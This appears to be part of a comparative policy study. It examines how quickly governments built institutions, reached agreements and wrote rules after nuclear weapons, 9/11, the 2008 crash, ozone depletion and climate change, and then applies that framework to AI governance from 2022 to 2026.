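Six factors might explain the differences in speed: a sudden, visible demonstration of the danger, plans made in advance, state ownership of the technology, fear of a rival, whether the costs fall on a few people or on many, and organised opposition. Three other cases help to test these explanations: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the US government's reorganisation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the tightening of bank regulation after the 2008 crash.

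### Windows and bursts

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the usual version of the "window of opportunity" idea in 1984. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe it as three separate processes. Public attention shifts abruptly from one problem to another. Specialists slowly develop proposals, circulating papers and adjusting their ideas until colleagues find them workable and affordable. Elections and changes of public mood alter what politicians are willing to do. Large change becomes possible when people are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians want to adopt it, all at the same time, but most of these windows close before anyone uses them.

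Kingdon's theory predicts that preparation will matter a great deal, because attention usually moves on before anyone can develop a good proposal from scratch. Later researchers distinguish getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted. According to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), vetoes and party numbers matter more at the adoption stage. In 1997 the Kyoto negotiators had a worried public and a worked-out text, but little chance of American ratification after 95 senators had voted against the terms.

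Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the histories of eight American issues, including pesticides, smoking and nuclear power. In their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), they argued that policy changes slowly for long periods and then very quickly in short bursts, a pattern political scientists call *punctuated equilibrium*. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, attributes the slow periods to the control that a small group of officials and companies can gain over a subject, often by making it look too technical for anyone else. Bursts come when outsiders force their way in with a different view of what the problem is.

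Nuclear power was their main case. In the 1950s Americans heard that reactors would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and Congress left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission, a joint congressional committee and the industry. Critics of reactor safety began to break up that arrangement in the late 1960s, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974. By then, Cairney notes, the reactor programme was too far advanced to reverse easily. The theory therefore predicts that organisations founded in a burst, and any mistakes in their design, will outlast the public interest that produced them.

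The climate record, with its short spells of drafting and long waits between them, fits this pattern. But many other histories would fit it too, and neither theory predicts when the next window will open. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found that only 334 of the 3,459 articles citing Kingdon's work between 2014 and 2022 applied it. They agree with critics that researchers have often defined and measured its concepts inconsistently. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* calls punctuated equilibrium useful but incomplete, because countries often react very differently to the same shock. After the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011, for example, Germany shut eight reactors within months, while Britain kept planning new ones.

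### A sudden, visible demonstration

Shocks seem to speed up the founding of institutions. Congress created a federal agency to screen airline passengers ten weeks after 11 September, and it created the Department of Homeland Security in under fifteen months. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments turned an older forum into the Financial Stability Board within seven months. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest rewriting of American banking law since the 1930s, within 22 months of the failure. The Atomic Energy Act took twelve months, which is in the middle of this range.

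A shock does not create an opportunity for reform by itself, however. Signé reports political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that much depends on whether the cause of the harm is clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. A heatwave killed about 70,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2003, but governments created no climate equivalent of a homeland security department. The cause of the destruction at Hiroshima was clear, but heatwaves also occur naturally, so scientists could say only that emissions had made the 2003 one more likely.

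The ozone case is the best test of whether fast adaptation requires a shock. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade.

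Sunstein and Benedick disagree about whether the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein shares the common view that it did, and argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the vividness of the discovery transformed the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disputes this in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). He told a Senate committee that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because their models did not predict it and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had found no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live. An international panel did not establish that CFCs were to blame until March 1988, six months after the signing.

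The dates mostly support Benedick's emphasis on foresight. The United States had begun asking other countries to restrict CFCs in 1983, and the Vienna treaty preceded news of the ozone hole. The hole could have sped up at most the last two of the thirteen years between the hypothesis and the protocol. Still, Benedick had some reason to stress foresight, since it made the treaty a greater achievement for its negotiators, and politicians may have had the hole in mind even when scientists advised them not to rely on it. Proof did more for the later amendments, which turned a halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out.

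The ozone hole was also hard to detect. American and Japanese satellites had passed over it, but Benedick explains that programmers had set the computers to reject readings that far below the models' predictions. The British group, measuring from balloons, hesitated to publish because its figures seemed unbelievable.

### Plans made in advance

In all of the fast cases, plans already existed. The War Department had a draft atomic energy bill before Hiroshima. The official history of the bomb project came out six days after the attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, so it must have been written beforehand. In early 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that terrorists would attack the American mainland and proposed a homeland security agency combining the border, customs, coastguard and disaster services.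 A congressman put the idea into a bill that March. President Bush opposed a new department for months after the September 11 attacks, then proposed one in June 2002, and Congress approved it before the end of the year.

The idea for the consumer protection bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act came from an article Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, published in 2007, before the crash. Governments had prepared for the ozone treaty even longer. According to Kummer Peiry, experts agreed on a world plan of action in 1977, and a committee set up under it shared scientific results until the mid-1980s, which gave the negotiators a shared set of findings.

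Preparation did not always help. The War Department's bill, the 1946 plan for international control and the proposed European carbon tax were all carefully worked out, but none was adopted.

Hindsight also makes preparation look more effective than it is. Cairney and Zahariadis note that the number of possible solutions to public problems is almost unlimited, so a historian can nearly always find someone who proposed a reform before the event that led to it. Comparing these cases with a shock of similar size for which nobody had a plan would give stronger evidence, but none of the cases here fits that description.

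Institutions with plans already drawn up were founded faster, but the plans did less to make them ready. The Department of Homeland Security brought together 22 agencies and more than 170,000 employees in March 2003. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the department's disaster agency responded so badly that its director resigned. Congress's auditors put the merger on their list of high-risk programmes in 2003 and were still listing parts of the department's management twenty years later. Strategic Air Command had a similar problem in 1948, when it had a mission but few crews who could hit a target.

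### Who owned the technology

A government that owns a technology can change how it is run by giving orders to its own employees. The US government had that power over the bomb in 1945 and over most of the agencies that went into the Department of Homeland Security, but not over the banks in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act is a useful comparison because Congress passed it nearly as fast.

The Dodd-Frank Act left regulators to write about 400 rules, and five years after it passed they had finished roughly two-thirds of them. The rule that stops banks from trading on their own account with insured deposits was not finished until December 2013 and did not apply until July 2015. In 2010, regulators from the main financial centres agreed on Basel III, a new international standard for the capital that banks must hold against losses, and gave banks until 2019 to meet it in full. They added a last part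 in 2017. When American regulators proposed to adopt that part in 2023, banks ran television advertisements against it, and the regulators went back to rewrite it.

Congress also relaxed some of the rules. In 2018 it raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. The EU similarly narrowed its climate reporting rules by raising the minimum size of the companies they covered.

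State ownership did nothing to speed up agreement between rivals. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and could have limited them without persuading any company, but they did not do so until 27 years after Hiroshima. Ownership could even slow a government down. People harmed by American bomb tests and uranium mining had a claim against the government itself, which had kept the health records secret and defended itself in court for years. A federal judge in Utah found in favour of some of them in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 on the ground that the law did not allow them to sue over that kind of government decision.

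### A feared rival

Fear of the Soviet Union sped up measures that added to American strength, such as the hydrogen bomb and NATO, and slowed down those that would have limited it, beginning with the 1946 plan for international control.

Later cases divide the same way. In 2001 Americans feared al-Qaeda, which they could neither negotiate with nor deter, and Congress gave the police and intelligence services powers it had refused them in the 1990s. In the climate talks, the United States feared China's competition more than its emissions, and the Senate would not accept limits that did not apply to China.

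Rivalry was not necessary, though. The bank reforms of 2010 happened without a foreign enemy. In the ozone talks, commercial rivalry helped. American companies had given up most CFC spray cans after a 1978 ban, and European producers had taken the lead in the market. From 1983 the United States asked Europe to make the same change, which would cost American firms almost nothing. European delegates suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty that would create a market for them.

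### Who paid and who organised

The two nuclear entries under integration are the closest the table has to a controlled experiment, because the same country passed both laws about the same technology. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, they held back because insurers would cover only about $60 million for an accident, while one government study estimated the worst-case damage at up to $7 billion. In September 1957, three years after the industry came into existence, Congress gave it what it had asked for by capping its liability at $560 million and promising to pay up to $500 million of that.

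Uranium miners, many of them Navajo, and people living downwind of the Nevada test site waited decades for federal compensation. Testing there began in January 1951, but Congress did not pass the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act until October 1990. The act offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers, and $100,000 to miners. Families near the site of the first nuclear test, in New Mexico, became eligible only in 2025, eighty years after the explosion.

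A few firms stood to gain a great deal from the liability law, and taxpayers, who carried the risk, hardly noticed it. The miners and their neighbours were poor, scattered and often already ill. Political scientists have long expected this kind of result, because a company that stands to gain or lose a million dollars has a reason to hire a lobbyist, while a million people who each stand to gain or lose one dollar do not.

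Sunstein applies a related argument to whole countries. American officials expected the benefits of the Montreal Protocol to far exceed its costs. The EPA and the president's economic advisers both concluded that ozone loss could cause over five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The expected benefits were so large that the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed. For Kyoto, influential studies found that the United States would pay a great deal and get little in return, even if every party complied. Sunstein concludes that these calculations drove the American decisions to support Montreal and reject Kyoto.

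When Sunstein republished the article in 2008, the lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that it played down large differences between ozone depletion and climate change and relied too much on cost-benefit analysis. The objection has some force, because CFCs were a few dozen chemicals made by a small number of companies, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, so the calculations were always likely to come out differently. The calculations also count only the costs and benefits a country expects at the time. Sunstein accepts this point and takes no position on whether the estimates for Kyoto were correct.

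Adding up costs and benefits for a whole country leaves out who within it pays, and the ozone talks show that a few companies can matter a lot. In the 1970s a senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". Benedick recalls that executives sat on official European delegations, and that his team found an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French producer, Atochem. In 1986 DuPont changed sides and backed an international freeze, and the protocol followed within a year. DuPont's chemists had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had an interest in making its foreign competitors stop too.

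The historian of physics Spencer Weart compares how nuclear weapons and climate change became political, and gives most weight to opposition. In Weart's account the bomb was "born political". The French physicists who measured the neutrons from fission in 1939 understood what the result could mean, and within months Einstein had written to Roosevelt. By 1943, before any bomb existed, scientists in the American project were planning a postwar campaign to inform the public. After the war they gave speeches, wrote articles and taught classes for congressmen.

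Climate change became political slowly. By 1960 a few scientists were warning officials about carbon dioxide, but they weren't sure the danger was real, and for decades they asked only for better research. The EPA published a report in 1983 that predicted dangerous effects, and the Reagan administration attacked it as an argument for regulation. By the late 1980s many leading climate scientists wanted strict limits on emissions. The fossil fuel industry then began a campaign to cast doubt on their work, eventually spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Weart thinks the atomic scientists had an easier opponent, since militarism and chauvinism are powerful but diffuse, whereas the fossil fuel industry and its political allies are rich and well organised.

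This explains the Atomic Energy Act well. When scientists won civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, there was no private nuclear industry to object, and their opponents were a few generals and their allies in Congress. The same explanation fits the treaties less well, because by 1950 the bomb had organised supporters, including the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs, the weapons laboratories and McMahon's committee, and most of them opposed at least one limit on it. Weart also observes that debate on both subjects split into left and right as soon as governments considered regulating an important industry. By the late 1960s, critics of nuclear power faced an actual industry, and their fight was much more like the one over climate.

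### If nobody had dropped the bomb

If Japan had surrendered in late July 1945, after the first test but before Hiroshima, the United States would still have had the bomb, the factories, the draft bill and scientists who were eager to talk. It could not have kept the project secret for long. The project had cost about $2 billion, which most of Congress had approved without knowing what it was for. In March 1945 James Byrnes, then the head of war mobilisation, had warned Roosevelt to expect a relentless investigation if it failed. A weapon that arrived too late to use would have drawn the same scrutiny.

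Congress would then have debated a film of a desert explosion instead of photographs of a ruined city. Some of the people involved expected the difference to matter. Edward Teller, who later led the push for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Szilárd on 2 July 1945 that people needed to learn that the next war would be fatal, and that "actual combat-use might even be the best thing" for this purpose.

Without Hiroshima, the Atomic Energy Commission would probably have been founded a year or two later, with less public pressure for civilian control. The National Security Act and NATO had other causes and would have come at about the same time. Stalin ordered his crash programme only after Hiroshima, so the Soviet programme would likely have been slower. By the time of a Soviet test in 1951 or 1952, the United States would already have been fighting in Korea and spending heavily on arms for that reason.

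All this is guesswork, but two real weapons come close to the imagined case. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, yet governments built thousands of them, and the campaign against testing took off only after fallout from a hydrogen bomb test injured Japanese fishermen. Biological weapons have had no demonstration comparable to Hiroshima either. Britain proposed a separate ban on them in 1968, and governments signed a treaty in 1972, which was very fast for arms control. Most governments had decided that germ weapons were of little military use, and they agreed to do without inspectors. A demonstration may therefore matter less for treaties than how much the armed forces want the weapon.

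### What the cases can separate

The table shows how six decisions score on the six explanations. Depending on the decision, years are counted from the bombing of Hiroshima, the 2001 attacks, the failure of Lehman Brothers, the 1974 ozone hypothesis, or the Rio Earth Summit.

| Decision | Visible shock | Plan ready | State owned what had to change | Feared rival | Costs fell on a few | Organised opposition | Years |
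|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Scientists, to the first draft | 1 |
| Homeland Security Act | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Public employees' unions, briefly | 1¼ |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Banks, in disgrace at the time | 1¾ |
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Producers, until some changed sides | 13 |
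| SALT I | Yes | No, until the 1960s | Yes | Yes | No | Parts of the armed forces | 27 |
| SEC climate rule | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Business groups and several states | 31¾ |

Visible shocks were associated with fast adaptation only where one government could act alone. SALT I followed the clearest shock of the six but still took 27 years. The fastest decisions involved state ownership, but so did one of the slowest. The Dodd-Frank Act shows that a legislature can pass a law about private companies almost as quickly as one about government departments, although putting it into practice takes much longer. Fear of a rival is a better guide to which way a government will move than to how fast.

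Costs and opposition explain integration best. Industry fought the climate rule and the bank rules for years, and DuPont, the main American producer affected by the ozone talks, changed sides just before the treaty. But we cannot separate the two explanations using these cases, because industry opposed action in every case where the costs fell on a few companies and in no others. When DuPont found substitutes, a treaty would cost it less, so it also had less reason to oppose one. We also cannot tell how much preparation adds to the effect of a shock, because all three decisions that came within two years had at least some plans ready beforehand.

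The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember Hiroshima, 11 September and Lehman Brothers partly because governments did so much afterwards, and shocks that changed little, like the heatwave of 2003, are easier to leave out. A fuller list would probably make sudden demonstrations look like an even weaker explanation for fast adaptation.

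## What governments have done about AI since 2022

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, the release showed the public something specialists had been working on for years, though it frightened far fewer people. It is a reasonable start event, and a convenient one because December 2026 is almost exactly four years later.

Response times look very different when counted from other starting events. In the autumn of 2012, a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most researchers adopted its method, deep learning, which ChatGPT also uses. Britain founded an institute for testing AI eleven years after AlexNet's win and eleven months after ChatGPT's release. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks with little human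 help. The United States government issued an order on testing such models only eight weeks later.

| Kind | Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 11 | Running under a new name |
| Founding | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 11 | Running under its third name |
| Founding | UN scientific panel | August 2025 | 33 | Has had members since February 2026 |
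| Founding | US "Super Intelligence Force" | October 2026 | 46 | Two months old |
| Agreement | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 11 | Not binding |
| Agreement | Council of Europe convention | May 2024 | 18 | Open for signature, without China |
| Integration | China's rules on generative AI | July 2023 | 7 | In force since August 2023 |
| Integration | EU AI Act | May 2024 | 18 | Partly in force, main deadline postponed |
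| Integration | California's law on the largest models | September 2025 | 34 | In force since January 2026 |
| Integration | US order on testing models | June 2026 | 42 | Voluntary for companies |

### New organisations

In the spring of 2023 the British government set up a small task force on advanced AI. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's aim as ensuring that Britain and the world "are not caught off guard" by progress in AI. That week the Biden administration announced an American institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was formerly the National Bureau of Standards, whose director sat on Roosevelt's uranium committee in 1939.

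Congress took about as long to pass the Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima as ministers took to found the two AI institutes. But the ministers did so by announcement instead of by law, so later ministers could close the institutes the same way.

Later governments in Britain and the United States have kept their AI safety institutes open but changed what they are for. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse and brought it closer to the national security agencies, as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reported. The institute dropped bias and free speech from its remit but kept testing the same companies' models. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary told it to concentrate on national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it had been renamed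 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI, a term that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel chief (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. All of them already have full-time jobs running something else, as the members of Roosevelt's uranium committee did, so the force is a new institution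 only in a loose sense.

The United Nations has moved more slowly. Governments agreed in principle to a scientific panel on AI at a summit in September 2024. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman 2026), there was no appetite at the summit for an ambitious institutional design "and even less money". The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Like the IPCC, on which it is loosely modelled, the panel has no power over anyone.

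A less formal group had already done much of the same work. At Bletchley, governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international assessment of AI's risks. His team published the first full *International AI Safety Report* 14 months later, in January 2025. The IPCC took 21 months to finish its first report.

### What the testing institutes can do

The two institutes exist to find out what new models can do before the public or an enemy does. By the autumn of 2024, a year after their founding, they were jointly examining new models before release, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission needed two years to make bombs in quantity. The institutes had an easier job because the companies had already built the models and chose to give the institutes access.

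The American centre did not keep the government from being caught off guard in April 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that after the release of Claude Mythos and a similar OpenAI model, the White House put together a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. It also reports that weeks later, the agency that defends the country's power grids and other critical systems still had no access to Mythos. IFP has a reason to stress how unready the government was, because it wants a larger budget for the centre, but these specific events are hard to explain any other way.

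The centre has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, $10 million from Congress and the rest from a loan. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for about forty people, with nothing left for computers. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. The president's request for 2027 was $27 million, close to IFP's figure for a minimal version of the centre, and officials wrote it before Mythos came out. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

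Britain spends far more than the United States relative to the size of its government. Its AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match the British share of government spending. Measured against total public spending, the equivalent is closer to $350 million, which is still more than twenty times the American centre's budget.

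More money would not solve all of the centre's problems. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that federal salaries are capped at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even average AI specialists, and that no statute authorises the centre. Its leadership has also been unstable. A director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials because of trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

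#### The American order of June 2026

In late May 2026 the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an order on AI testing, to which it had already invited AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. One difference was how long the government could examine a powerful new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30.

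Developers take part voluntarily, and the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out using it to create compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It covers cyberattack abilities but not biological weapons or loss of human control. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, sets a classified threshold for which models the order covers, and its director decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake, and proposes that government-sponsored research centres check the work.

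Officials finished the details of the scheme in August, but the White House had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NIST centre had been publishing its own test results, including two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but in June newspapers reported that the administration had told it to stop. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre go on publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Senator McMahon similarly complained in 1949 that he could not find out how many atomic bombs the United States had.

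#### Who can stop a release

| Body | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop or withdraw one? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| US testing centre at NIST | No | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes, for services offered to the public |

The European Union and China gave regulators these powers, while Britain and the United States built up technical teams that lack them. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but has had that power for only four months.

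Britain may soon change its laws on AI. The Labour government promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024 but did not introduce one. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced measures that include changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026; Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). Ministers then added a clause to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed access to models and a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British law.

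If the clause passes by the end of 2026, the British institute will have worked for three years before anyone was legally required to cooperate with it.

### Summits, a convention and talks with China

At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should cooperate to address the risk. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

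The summits have since focused less on safety. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and Chesterman writes that many attendees described it as closer to a trade show. Startups Magazine reported that Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on transparent, safe and trustworthy AI, citing national security and global governance. A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another declaration without obligations.

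The only binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council's members adopted the text in May 2024, and the first countries, including the United States and Britain, signed it that September. It requires governments to ensure their use of AI respects human rights and democracy, but it exempts national security and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. China and Russia took no part. Like the treaty on cluster bombs, it is an agreement among friendly countries, so it offers little evidence of how fast rivals can agree.

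American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the two governments' first formal talks on AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check the other's compliance. Another round of talks in July 2026 dealt partly with Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones, which Chinese officials defended as a standard technique, Reuters reported that November. On a visit to China the same month, Trump said that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI (quoted in Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*).

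The two leading countries have no binding agreement to limit AI and are not negotiating a draft of one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched how one might come about. The national institutes would grow into an international agency, and countries would have to accept its inspections to buy the most advanced chips. Belfield expected this to take "years or decades", as the nuclear energy regime had. Two years later, governments have not taken the later steps, and the United States no longer has the commitment to regulation that the proposal depended on.

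### Rules for companies

China was quickest. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the government issued the final version in July. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator could act within months because it already controlled what appeared online, and the rules are as much about political content as about safety. A general law on AI has taken longer. The cabinet put one on its legislative plan in 2023. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

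The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few uses and putting duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. Chatbots did not fit this scheme because they have so many uses, so lawmakers spent much of 2023 adding duties for general-purpose models. They adopted the Act in May 2024, three years after the proposal, compared with three and a half years for the European carbon market.

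The AI Act's bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules, which were the core of the original proposal, were due to follow in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and businesses complained about the burden. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the EU moved the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The EU had also postponed its climate reporting rules before most companies had to comply. If the December 2027 date holds, the high-risk rules will first apply six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them.

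In the United States, most binding AI rules come from the states. Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses in May 2024 and later delayed it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on the largest models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. The law he signed requires developers of those models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

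The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states enforcing these laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state laws in court. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) interprets this order together with the one he signed in June 2026. Congress has not passed a general AI law. On the day Trump signed the June order, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has a section on the testing centre. Kornbluh lists several newer bills, including one that would require independent testing before release and one that would require a working off switch.

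The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors to check them, and have a committee of each board read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that turning these steps into law might make sense over time. The recommendations on climate reporting also began as a voluntary scheme for boards and auditors, and Britain made them binding three and a half years later.

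Existing agencies can sometimes act without a new law. In the summer of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914, opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI under its old power over unfair or deceptive business practices. By late October it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could force it to change the design of its models. Mark Carney similarly argued in 2015 that financial regulators already had a duty to look into climate change. That was 23 years after Rio, while the FTC opened its inquiry less than four years after ChatGPT's release. An inquiry is a weaker form of adaptation than a rule, because the agency can drop it without explaining why, and the FTC's chairman now also sits on Trump's task force.

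### Four years after each start

| | August 1949 | June 1996 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | A commission that owns all fissile material and has made about 170 bombs; a bomber command; a Department of Defense | A treaty secretariat and a scientific panel | Two testing institutes, a UN panel, a European AI Office |
| Agreement between rivals | None | A worldwide treaty without binding limits, and talks on adding them | Declarations without obligations |
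| Integration | Almost none, since there was no private nuclear industry | Governments count their emissions | Binding rules on companies in China, the EU and some American states |

The new organisations for nuclear weapons were by far the strongest of the three at this stage. The climate secretariat and the IPCC could only collect and assess information, and most of the bodies founded for AI have the same limit. The European AI Office is the exception, with powers that go beyond this.

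Governments have made about as much progress toward international agreement on AI as they had on nuclear weapons at the same stage, and less than they had on climate change. In August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, Washington and Moscow had been negotiating at the United Nations for three years without agreement. In June 1996, four years after the Rio summit, governments had a climate treaty in force and were eighteen months from adopting the Kyoto Protocol. Climate diplomats had a head start because they had begun work years before Rio, which concluded their first round of bargaining, whereas ChatGPT was released before any bargaining over AI had begun.

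AI is well ahead of nuclear weapons and climate change on integration. Congress passed its law on liability for reactor accidents twelve years after Hiroshima, and the European carbon market opened more than twelve years after Rio. Part of AI's lead comes from the choice of start event. The EU was working on its AI Act before ChatGPT, and the Act came eleven and a half years after AlexNet in 2012, about as long as the other two took. But China's rules and California's law drew little on work done before 2022, and both came faster than anything comparable for nuclear weapons or climate change.

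The AI laws also require less. California's makes a company publish a safety plan but lets the company decide what the plan contains, while the carbon market made a power station pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide it released. Britain's 2013 regulation on publishing emissions might be a fairer comparison with California's law, but it came 21 years after Rio, so AI regulation still came much faster.

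### AI and the six explanations

| Explanation | Atomic Energy Act | SEC climate rule | AI since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shock | Yes | No | No single one |
| Plan ready | Yes | Yes | Many, in competition |
| State owned what had to change | Yes | No | No |
| Feared rival | Partly | No | Yes |
| Costs fell on a few | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organised opposition | Scientists, to the first draft | Business groups and several states | AI companies, to particular proposals |

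AI scores like the climate rule on almost everything except fear of a rival.

Chesterman argues that major change in the world's institutions needs a crisis, though he accepts the Montreal Protocol as an exception. He contrasts climate change, where scientists broadly agree but governments still struggle to act, with AI, which is moving fast and has no consensus at all. Mythos is the closest thing to a shock so far, but it demonstrated a danger without causing a disaster, more like the first nuclear test than Hiroshima. Chesterman notes signs that worry about cyberattacks was changing governments' calculations by mid-2026. The United States responded to Mythos in eight weeks with an order that does not require companies to do anything.

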